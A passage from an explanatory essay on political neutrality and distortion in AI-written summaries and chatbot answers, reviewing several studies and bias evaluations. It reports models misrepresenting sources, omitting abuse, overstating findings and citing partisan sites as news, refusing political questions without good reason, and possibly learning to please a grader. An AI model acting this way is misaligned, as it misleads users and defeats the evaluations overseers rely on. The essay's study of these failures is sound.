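Line 6 is false, but the premises support the narrower claim that no summary can be neutral for every purpose and by every set of values at once. A summary can still be neutral between named parties, for a stated purpose and in a stated sense. For example, a summary of the hotel contract can be neutral between the council and the owner. This is easier because the people who wrote the contract specified who the parties are and what they disagree about. Users of a general chatbot usually haven't specified these things, so its developers have to make assumptions that some users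 would reject.

Although no summary is perfectly neutral, some are more slanted than others. In the imagined Eastmere survey, support for the closure was 14 points higher after people read Summary A than after they read the full report, but only one point lower after they read Summary B. The council could not excuse the 14-point difference by pointing out that both summaries took a stance.

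## What studies of AI summaries have found

Researchers have compared thousands of AI summaries with the original texts and found four kinds of distortion. A summary can leave out something that matters (omission), change the tone or meaning of what it keeps (rewording), or make stronger claims than the source supports (overstatement). If the software also finds its own sources, it may rely on poor or one-sided ones (source choice).

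Some distortions are errors that readers on any side would reject after seeing the source. Others are choices that readers with different purposes could reasonably disagree about. Each of the four kinds of distortion can be either an error or a choice, as these invented summaries of the Eastmere vote show.

| | Any reader would reject it | Readers could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Answering "Where will people sleep in April?" with the hotel rooms but not their June opening date | Leaving out the repair bill |
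| Rewording | "Residents at the meeting backed the closure" | "The council narrowly voted to close the shelter" |
| Overstatement | "The building has never passed a fire inspection" | "The building is unsafe" |
| Source choice | Presenting the council's press release as independent reporting | Using the newspaper's account but not a housing charity's |

### News summaries that drift to the centre

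In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries keep the political slant of the articles they condense. They took 1,000 news articles from a collection labelled by slant, with about a third each from the left, centre and right. Nine models each wrote four short summaries of every article: one meant to be faithful to the original, one centrist, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine models, labelled all the summaries.

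Random guesses would match the article's label a third of the time, and the faithful summaries matched it only slightly more often. Of these, the summaries by xAI's Grok 4 had the highest match rate, at 44%. Across the whole experiment, most of the summaries whose labels didn't match the article's were labelled centre.

Errors by the judge, Gemini, could explain much of this. In a separate test on 12,000 full articles, Gemini's agreement with the original labels was 0.205, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With three equal groups, that means it matched the labels of about 47% of articles (1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3). It also tended to label too many articles as centre. The 44% rate for summaries is only slightly below 47%, so it doesn't show that the summaries lost much of the original slant.

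Gemini's labelling is less likely to explain the results for deliberately slanted summaries. It labelled 95% of Grok 4's left-leaning summaries as left, so it could recognise a strongly worded slant. It labelled only 52% of DeepSeek V3.2's as left, which suggests that DeepSeek wrote milder text than requested. Right-leaning summaries matched their instructions less often, at 83% for Grok 4, 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (against 85% for its left-leaning summaries) and 32% for DeepSeek. Either the models wrote milder text when asked to lean right, or Gemini was less likely to recognise a slant in that direction. People did not label the summaries, so we can't tell which from this study.

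Kennedy and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models favour cautious, centrist language, and that Grok 4 differs because xAI tries to avoid needless refusals. This is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without that training.

Whether a summary is at fault for being more centrist than the original article depends on the article. If a columnist argues for lower immigration and the summary reads like a balanced report, it misrepresents the columnist, and people on both sides of the immigration debate could see that. But if a news report calls a tax rise a "grab" and the summary calls it an "increase", some readers will dislike the change in tone and others will welcome it.

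### The polarization index

An earlier study of older models, *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* by Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, found a left lean instead. The study used 20,344 news articles from 2019 to 2024 about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM-2) summarised each article with no stated viewpoint, then from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and from a pro-Republican one.

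The researchers measured slant with a "polarization index", P:

P = diff(D_Dem, D_Neutral) − diff(D_Rep, D_Neutral)

Each D is a set of summaries, and "diff" is how well a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, can tell two sets apart. Suppose a classifier correctly tells the default summaries from the pro-Democratic ones 80% of the time, and from the pro-Republican ones 84% of the time. P is then 80 − 84 = −4, which means the default summaries are closer to the pro-Democratic ones. The study's average P was negative on all five issues, ranging from −2.05 for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63 for guns. The most extreme single value, also for guns, was −9.49.

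One example is an article about hoax calls reporting shootings at schools in New Mexico. The default summary included a passage about "the urgent need for gun control and stricter gun laws", in almost the same words as the pro-Democratic version. If the article reported only the calls, the model added this political demand, and gun control campaigners should reject the summary as firmly as gun owners would.

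But the index can't show that the summaries were more liberal than the articles, because the calculation doesn't use the articles. A faithful summary of a report that favours gun control will resemble a pro-Democratic summary. Vijay and colleagues used a range of outlets to balance the viewpoints, which reduces this problem but doesn't show whether summarising changed the slant of any particular article.

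The score also depends on how the model writes its partisan versions. If it fills the pro-Republican summaries with stock phrases such as "traditional values", a classifier will identify them easily, and P will be negative even if the default summaries are exactly halfway between the parties. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, the right-leaning summaries seemed milder than the left-leaning ones, which would tend to raise P. The two studies would therefore be hard to compare even if they had used the same models.

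A score of zero does not prove neutrality either. Summaries made of random words would score zero, because a classifier could distinguish them equally easily from each partisan set. The size of the score is also a poor guide to what a reader would notice, since a classifier may be relying on a single giveaway phrase. For instance, the pro-Democratic summary of the hoax calls contains the words "As a democrat newspaper".

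### What summaries of life stories lose

Most of what goes wrong when a model summarises somebody's life can't be measured on a political scale from left to right. Subbiah and colleagues used interviews in which 154 Americans described their lives as if outlining the chapters of a novel. The transcripts averaged about 3,500 words. Because the interviews were confidential, the researchers used only small open models that they could run on secure computers: two versions of Meta's Llama and one of Alibaba's Qwen. Three psychology researchers then read eight of the interviews in full and assessed the summaries.

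The summary that attributed a "hatred for white people" to a Black interviewee comes from this study. The rewording was clearly wrong, because the interviewee had not expressed that attitude. In another interview, a man described doing well at school before family problems contributed to his addiction. A model left out the early success and wrote that his entire life had revolved around addiction. The omission produced an overstatement that anyone who read the transcript would reject.

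The psychologists also repeatedly noticed that the models left out or played down painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. Another summary reported a father's murder matter-of-factly, and another left out the sexual abuse that a woman had discussed at length. Subbiah and colleagues think safety training may have made the model less likely to mention the abuse.

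These omissions are harder to classify because the researchers had asked for summaries that focused on how each person finds meaning in life. A reader might accept a summary that left out a death the person had mentioned only briefly, but that focus doesn't justify leaving out abuse that a woman chose to discuss at length. A psychologist studying recovery from trauma would draw the wrong conclusions from summaries that left such things out. The models also tended to make the stories upbeat. When asked for each person's core values, they most often listed "resilience", "family" and "personal growth".

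In another part of the study, the researchers added a sentence giving the interviewee's race and sex to the request and left the interview unchanged. When the sentence identified the interviewee as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list values such as self-awareness or personal growth. One of the Llama models listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women. The interviews already contained any evidence of hard work, so the added sentence should not have changed the answer.

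Many of the differences were small, and Subbiah and colleagues accept that some of the models may still be good enough for practical use. The psychologists' ratings are weak evidence for comparing groups of people, because they covered only eight interviews and pairs of raters agreed exactly only 58% of the time. But the specific examples don't depend on those averages, because anyone with the transcript can check that a brother died.

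### The same facts about a different person

In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) ran a much larger test, changing only a person's demographic details. They began with 70 short requests, such as applications for loans and visas, each with points for and against approval. They varied the applicant's age (25, 45 or 65), sex and background (Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European-American, African-American or Mexican). Some versions stated the sex and background, and others only implied them through a name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarised the requests in English and Dutch.

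A script then masked the demographic words in each summary, and a model decided from what remained whether to approve the request. The decisions hardly differed between groups, which suggests that the summaries did not make some applicants look more deserving than others. The only significant difference was for age in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and the researchers warn that one such result could easily arise by chance among so many comparisons. The length and tone of the summaries were also much the same across groups.

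But when the same models decided on the full requests directly, they favoured women, younger people and African-American applicants. So a model that makes biased decisions may still summarise the evidence fairly.

Huijzer and Chen also told the models to write extractive summaries, which copy wording from the source, hoping that less rewording would mean less bias. They reported no results for this instruction because they had found so little bias to remove. Their study leaves open whether copying would reduce bias in a model that does treat people differently.

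In Rickman's study of social-care notes, Google's Gemma played down women's health problems and wrote more negative summaries about men. In social care, a negative tone may help the men because it makes their needs look more serious.

Several differences between the two studies could explain why only Rickman found a clear problem. The requests averaged 120 words, which leaves a summariser little to omit, whereas the care notes, written by social workers, ran from 200 to 500. Rickman counted individual words and topics, while Huijzer and Chen mainly looked for changes large enough to affect a decision. Huijzer and Chen may also have chosen two models that would have passed Rickman's test, as Meta's Llama 3 did.

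Rickman did not test whether care managers who read Gemma's summaries would offer women less help. The difference between the summaries is still an error by any reader's standard, because the paired notes described the same needs.

### Speakers who disappear from a debate

In *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) used four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Mistral and Phi-4, to summarise 93 European Parliament debates, with 2,976 speeches by 719 speakers. Each model first reduced every speech to its issue, position, argument, proposals and a few quotations, then combined these notes into a summary of the whole debate.

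To measure how well a summary represented each speaker, the researchers had a separate model, Alibaba's Qwen3, use the summary to reconstruct what that person had said. They scored the reconstruction by how close it was in meaning to the original notes on the speech. A score near 0 usually meant that the summary left the speaker out, though it could also mean that the summary attributed the speaker's argument to somebody else. Reconstructions by other models on a small sample received similar scores.

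All four models represented some parts of a debate better than others. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured people who spoke early. Mistral and Phi-4, which are much smaller, favoured those who spoke at the end and ignored many in the middle altogether. For Claude, the researchers fitted this curve:

ln(μ ÷ (1 − μ)) = −0.700 − 1.934x + 1.407x²

Here μ is the expected score and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At the start, the right-hand side is −0.700, which gives an expected score of 0.33. Halfway through, it is −0.700 − 0.967 + 0.352 = −1.315, which gives 0.21.

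Cunningham and colleagues also tried some remedies. One was to tell the model to give equal attention to all speakers. Another was a layered method, in which the model summarised all the positions together, then all the arguments, and so on, before combining the results. Their equations give these scores for Claude:

| | Start of debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
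| Told to give equal attention | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Layered method | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The request for equal attention mainly helped people who spoke near the start, although the resulting increase in inequality was not statistically significant. The layered method narrowed the gap by representing the early speakers less well, without improving the others' scores. Claude's layered summaries were shorter than its default ones, which may explain part of the loss. The smaller models gained more from this method. Mistral's average score rose from 0.07 to 0.14, and Phi-4's from 0.10 to 0.13.

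How faithfully the models represented speakers also varied by political group, even after the researchers accounted for speaking order. Claude represented members of The Left more faithfully than members of other groups, and the gap was largest with the far-right group Identity and Democracy. Phi-4 also favoured The Left when it used the layered method or grouped the speakers' points by type. The cause is unknown. The models may handle some political views better than others, or speakers from The Left may have made more distinctive points, which are easier to recover from a summary.

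Any member of the Parliament would object if a summary credited their argument to an opponent. Whether a summary should represent all speakers equally is more debatable. If five speakers make the same point, a reader who wants to know the main arguments needs to read it only once, but a voter who wants to know what a particular member said needs the summary to cover that member's speech. Cunningham and colleagues' score suits the voter, but it would penalise a summary that served the first reader well.

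### Scientific findings stated too broadly

Researchers usually limit their conclusions to the people and conditions they studied, and a summariser can easily leave those limits out. Suppose a trial found that weekly exercise classes reduced falls among 120 women over 80 during one winter. The summary "Exercise classes reduce falls in older people" might be true, but it extends the finding to men, people in their sixties and every season, which the trial did not study.

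*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the researchers explicitly asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so developers can't assume that general improvements in their models will solve the problem. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

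The researchers suggest testing models for overgeneralisation and lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Lowering the temperature would not fix the problem if the model's most probable wording is already too broad.

Readers of any political or moral outlook can see that "older people" covers more than "women over 80". Most overstatements of this sort are therefore errors, and they are easier to demonstrate than a poor choice of facts because the limiting words are in the source. Some cases are less clear. A doctor might consider "older women" a fair description of the people in the trial, while a statistician might want the exact age. How much precision a summary can drop depends partly on how the reader will use it, as the earlier argument about inductive risk suggests.

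### Where chatbots find their facts

A summary can be faithful to its source and still mislead readers if the source hides its political purpose. In September 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of 168 chatbot answers about American elections. Its analysts gave seven chatbots prompts that involved twelve partisan sites designed to look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of these sites, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

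ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). That is too few answers to rank the chatbots in between. The prompts concerned sites NewsGuard had already picked out, so the overall rate is not an estimate for election questions in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources in chatbot answers.

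Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. But the progressive networks published much more often during the period, so the chatbots may have cited them more because there was more to find. That would explain the imbalance without any political preference in the models, but readers would still get a one-sided selection.

The American broadcaster NPR found a similar problem in October. When its reporters asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, the answer put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), the Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. ChatGPT cited the site's network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. NPR could not find out who runs the sites. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites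 pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so developers can do something about the problem.

A voter may reasonably want to read a candidate's own case, and a chatbot can cite campaign material for that purpose, but presenting the material as local journalism is different. McCann's supporters would presumably object too if an opponent's campaign presented its material that way.

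The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers on elections contained at least one factual error, the kind of failure readers of any party would reject. The chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. Citing these outlets isn't always a mistake, since an answer about the Chinese government's position might properly cite the Global Times, as long as it makes clear who controls the paper.

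Chatbots are not necessarily worse than the search results they replace. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard to compare AI answers with ordinary search results. Both cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates, but the chatbots failed less often. Failures included a chatbot repeating a false story as true and a search in which every relevant link on the first page gave false information.

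Good sources can greatly improve an answer. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes research in which models judged whether claims were true. The best set-up scored 0.90 out of 1 when the researchers supplied selected evidence, compared with 0.27 without it. When the models searched for themselves, NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources they cited as generally credible, but the outlets leaned left overall. The fact-checking site PolitiFact was the most common source, followed by outlets such as the Associated Press and CNN.

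Some readers would want a chatbot to correct that lean by adding credible conservative outlets. Others would want it to cite whoever has checked the claim most thoroughly, even if those organisations tend to be on one side. This disagreement can't be resolved with reliability ratings, because both groups would be choosing among sources already rated reliable.

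## Measuring even-handedness on contested questions

Researchers can check a summary against its source, but they have no such reference for a chatbot's answer to "Should Eastmere close the Dock Street shelter?" To score that answer for neutrality, they must first decide what a perfectly neutral answer would look like. Researchers define this so differently that the same chatbot can do well on one test and badly on another.

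### OpenAI's list of faults

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes. For each topic, OpenAI's researchers wrote a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. The neutral question about the US border with Mexico asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded".

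The researchers then looked for patterns in the models' answers and settled on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view on political grounds, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- repeating and amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- stressing one view where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one
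- refusing a political question without a good reason under the company's rules

Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The researchers checked its grades against reference answers they had written to show what objectivity should look like. An answer with none of the five faults would score 0, but even the reference answers scored above that.

OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, both older models, and says its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones.

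Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines "bias" and instead targets certain behaviours. These behaviours cover less than the company's stated aim that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. But a list of faults is more useful to a developer than a single score, because it shows what to fix.

OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT responses and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased. If only 0.1% were political, the same rate would mean that 10% of them were biased.

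The test also leaves out web search, so a chatbot would lose no marks for relying on partisan websites that pose as local newspapers.

### Anthropic's paired requests

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compares a model's answers with each other instead of with an ideal. It uses pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. It covers 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence, which gives 1,350 pairs.

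Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, describe a grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that reads both answers in a pair and chooses between three verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. It judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and stories on qualities that include originality. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5, so a pair at 0.51 counts the same as a pair at 0.99. A model's score is the percentage of its pairs that count as even-handed.

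This measure compares the two answers only with each other, so a model that wrote equally poor essays for both sides would pass. Partly for this reason, it helps that Anthropic also reports how often a model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing views. The grader rates each answer from 1, a direct and confident argument, to 5, an answer with so many caveats that its position is hard to make out. Ratings of 4 and 5 count as acknowledging opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did this most often, in 46% of its answers. Anthropic presents a high figure as a sign that a model considers counterarguments, but someone who asked for a persuasive essay might see it as a failure to do the job.

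The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. With 1,350 pairs, chance could move a score of 95% by about 1.2 points in either direction, so the order of the top four means little. The test conditions also differed, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

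Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives newer figures from the same set of pairs. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, so the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to about 23. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. With scores at 98%, the test has little room to show further progress. It also covers only single requests, mainly about American politics, so a high score does not guarantee even-handedness in a long conversation or about another country's disputes.

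### Four verdicts on Grok

Grok 4 came close to the top in Anthropic's test, but American readers rated Grok the furthest left of the models in another study. *AI's Political Architecture*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, describes the study, which he conducted with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They asked models released by late summer 2025 about contested subjects, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. They then asked a representative sample of Americans whether each answer was slanted and in which direction, and averaged the replies. Readers saw a noticeable left-wing slant in every major model except Gemini.

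The two results are compatible. A model could write equally strong essays for and against the death penalty and still favour abolition when asked whether to abolish it.

In the readers' test, an answer scores zero if people, on average, don't see it as leaning either way, so the zero point depends on who those people are. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did. If Republicans placed an answer 0.6 points to the left and Democrats placed it 0.1 points to the left, a sample with equal numbers of each would score it at 0.35 and one with 70% Republicans would score it at 0.45. Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the perceived slant, though, since even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives separate ratings.

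Democrats, Republicans and independents also all rated answers without a slant higher in quality. This may be partly because raters called answers unslanted when they liked them. Still, the ratings can be useful to developers. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, after a small change to the prompts, many models took a more neutral stance that more users trusted.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) instead compares models with Swedish political parties. Before that year's parliamentary election, researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues. The models produced just over 148,000 texts. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards a proposal, such as nationalising schools or cutting taxes, then compared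 the results with the parties' campaign positions. The models did not favour any one party and mostly ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT wrote mainly neutral texts. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender, where its texts showed more of Elon Musk's views.

A middle defined by parties' positions moves whenever a party changes its policy or loses its seats. An average over many issues can also hide opposite slants on different issues, so the results for particular issues, such as those on which Grok differed, are more informative than the overall position.

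Grok also writes xAI's encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* audited it against a written definition of neutrality. The researchers collected 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians who have served in governments around the world. Four AI judges rated every article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor". The judges considered 39% of the Grokipedia articles biased, compared with about 30% of the Wikipedia articles. Most of the biased articles were biased in favor of their subjects.

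The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' assessments of the politicians' parties. Grokipedia's articles were rated 0.22 points more favourable to politicians for each standard deviation their party was further to the economic right. Wikipedia's articles showed no significant tendency of this kind, but they were slightly more favourable to politicians whose parties supported gay rights or immigration. Either pattern could be partly deserved, since some politicians have better records than others and a judge who reads only the article can't easily tell which ones do.

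Grok was very even-handed in paired essays, but American readers saw it as left-wing, it differed from other models on some Swedish issues, and its encyclopedia favoured the economic right. Changes in Grok may explain some of this variation, because the tests took place at different times and xAI has repeatedly altered Grok's instructions. But the tests also used different kinds of writing and measured different things, so their results could have differed even if Grok had not changed.

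Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and a chatbot called Arya handled political questions very differently, and that some showed clearer partisan slants than others.

### A midpoint that depends on the language

Amayuelas and colleagues studied 11 models in 16 languages, comparing each model's neutral passages with its own passages for and against a position rather than using parties or readers as a standard. They converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a small program to separate the passages for the position from those against it. The program then placed the neutral passages on a line from −1 to +1, where zero is halfway between the model's own arguments for each side.

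This method doesn't require anyone to decide which side is left-wing. A disadvantage is that the ends of the scale can move, as can the neutral passages.

On all 14 topics, the neutral passages varied more between languages than between models, typically by a factor of more than three. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer can't fix the problem with a single correction for each language. The models also resembled one another, and the average pattern of any ten correlated with the pattern of the eleventh at 0.61.

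This is a problem for tests that use only English. OpenAI says its early results show the same main kinds of bias in other regions, but their amount or direction could still differ when people ask in Arabic or Hindi.

### One reply, five verdicts

Suppose a chatbot in Eastmere answers every question about the shelter with these words: "The council should keep the shelter open until the hotel is ready in June. People would have somewhere to sleep in April and May, although the building has failed its last two fire inspections."

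One resident asks why the council is right to close the shelter in March, and another asks why it is wrong. Both get this reply. Suppose also that the council has three parties, placed on a scale from −1 to +1. One wants to repair the building and keep it (−1), one wants to wait until June (0), and one wants to close the shelter in March (+1).

| Zero point | Verdict on the reply |
|---|---|
| Equally helpful answers to opposing requests | Neutral: both residents get the same words |
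| The middle of the parties | Neutral: it recommends the policy at 0 |
| No slant in the eyes of the average reader | Slanted: 55% of readers think it favours opponents of the closure, and 20% think it favours supporters |
| Halfway between the chatbot's own arguments for and against closing in March | Slanted: it scores −0.4, closer to the arguments against |
| A written definition that forbids taking sides | Slanted: it recommends a policy |

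The verdicts can change while the reply stays the same. If the party at −1 lost all its seats, the average position of the other two would be +0.5, and the reply would be half a point from the middle. If the council postponed the closure until June, many readers would probably see the reply as supporting the council.

These measures suit different uses of a chatbot. Equality between paired answers matters most to people who want help with an argument they have already chosen, such as speechwriters for rival candidates. It is less useful when an undecided voter asks an open question. There I would give more weight to readers' ratings and to a rule against unrequested opinions, because the voter may adopt whatever the chatbot recommends.

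### AI systems as judges

Human graders would need a long time to read thousands of political essays, so both companies use language models to grade them. Hall thinks companies should not rely on their own models for this. A model that acquired a slant in training may not detect the same slant in an answer. In his study with Westwood and Grimmer, AI graders' judgments about which answers were slanted often differed from those of American readers. Hall adds that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade their own models.

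Anthropic compared its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with other models. It agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. These percentages overstate how well the graders agreed, because most pairs were even-handed and graders could often agree by chance. If two graders each call 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they will agree on 82% of all pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 92% is then 10 points above chance out of a possible 18, or about 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Anthropic did the same calculation with the actual ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and got 0.55.

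Two graders may also agree because they share a slant. If they were trained on many of the same websites, they may make the same mistakes.

Where the graders disagreed, they seemed to apply different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest gap between them concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude failed such pairs because that answer did not give the argument the user had asked for.

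The choice of judge can change a score more than the choice of model. Amayuelas and colleagues applied a version of Anthropic's procedure to 12,318 pairs of passages and had three judges from different companies grade them. The share of pairs graded even-handed ranged from 85.9% with one judge to 97.2% with another. That 11-point gap is wider than the 8-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's ranking. A claim that a model is "95% even-handed" therefore means little unless readers know which judge produced the score.

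The four judges of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles differed even more. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, and DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. However, all four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. The gap was smallest in Grok's ratings, but the result still suggests that a model does not always favour its own writing.

The judges used a definition from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* repeated the test without the definition on 100 pairs of articles, and 86% of the ratings did not change. But models are usually trained on Wikipedia, so the judges may have learned from it what a neutral article sounds like, and removing the definition would not undo that.

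### Large differences and shared faults

Defenders of these tests can reply that a judge with a slant may still compare models correctly. Suppose one chatbot is 3 points left of neutral and another is 1 point left, but the judge treats 2 points left as neutral. The judge will place the first chatbot 1 point to the left and the second 1 point to the right. It gets the second chatbot's direction wrong but still correctly measures the 2-point gap between them.

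This is a good defence of findings such as Llama 4's 66%, which was 23 points below the next model. The judges' disagreement about Llama makes the exact size of the gap uncertain, but a small difference in preferences is unlikely to account for all of it. The defence is much weaker for a gap of two or three points, which could appear if the judge favoured one model's style. The defence also assumes that the judge's error is the same for every model. If the judge scores conservative arguments more harshly than liberal ones, for example, the error will depend on what each model wrote.

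Averages are more reliable than single scores. Amayuelas and colleagues built a scale from each model's own arguments, and three people checked it. On individual passages, their ratings correlated with the program's at only 0.31 to 0.37, although they correlated with one another's at 0.64. For averages across whole topics, the correlation with the program rose to between 0.51 and 0.77. A test like this can show that a model treats immigration differently from public transport, but it isn't reliable enough to judge whether a particular answer is slanted.

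Comparing models can't reveal a fault they all share. In the same study, all 11 models were least even-handed about gender, immigration and climate change. When the judge found a pair of answers uneven, the better answer was 11.5 times as likely to argue for the position (environmental policies, for example) as against it. The models also added more caveats to arguments against a position than to arguments for it, and refused to write them almost three times as often. A user who switched to the highest-ranked of the 11 models would still find the same imbalance on the same subjects.

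Training a model on a test can also weaken the test. OpenAI built its evaluation both to test its models and to train them. A model trained on a grader's scores may become more neutral, or it may only learn to write answers that the grader scores highly. Researchers could find out which by asking people across the political spectrum, whose ratings were not used in training, to rate the model's answers from before and after training.

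## What is given up for neutrality

Developers who make a chatbot less likely to take sides often make it worse at something else. The chatbot may refuse more questions, write longer answers, or withhold a judgement that the user wanted. Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate political neutrality and compare their drawbacks.

### Eight approximations

Four of the eight approaches apply to a single answer. Refusal means declining to answer. Avoidance means offering something related instead. For example, if a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, the system might reply that schools teach children aged 5 to 18. Reasonable pluralism means presenting all the reasonable views on a question. The term comes from Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. Output transparency means giving a slanted answer and describing its slant.

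Three more concern how one system behaves across many answers. Under uniform neutrality, it treats different users and comparable topics alike. For example, people in liberal and conservative states get the same help registering to vote, and a question about Donald Trump gets an answer similar in tone to one about Barack Obama. Under reflective neutrality, the system instead adopts each user's own slant. The name comes from therapists' practice of repeating a patient's thoughts back to them. System transparency means that the developer publishes the system's overall slant and, where possible, explains its origins.

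The last, neutrality through diversity, applies to the available AI systems as a group. Each system may have a slant, as long as they differ enough for people to compare or choose between them.

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on five qualities. Utility means giving users information they can act on. Safety means avoiding harm to users and others, and clarity means being open and easy to interpret. Fairness means treating all viewpoints impartially, and user agency means letting people control what information they get.

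| Technique | Usefulness | Safety | Clarity | Fairness | User agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Avoidance | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Reasonable pluralism | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Output transparency | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Uniform neutrality | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Reflective neutrality | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| System transparency | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Neutrality through diversity | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

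No technique meets every criterion. Uniform neutrality has four ticks and the others have three each, so the totals hardly separate them. Fisher and colleagues rate every technique as either safe or giving users control, but none as both. The safe ones limit what users can get, while the others carry some risk of harm.

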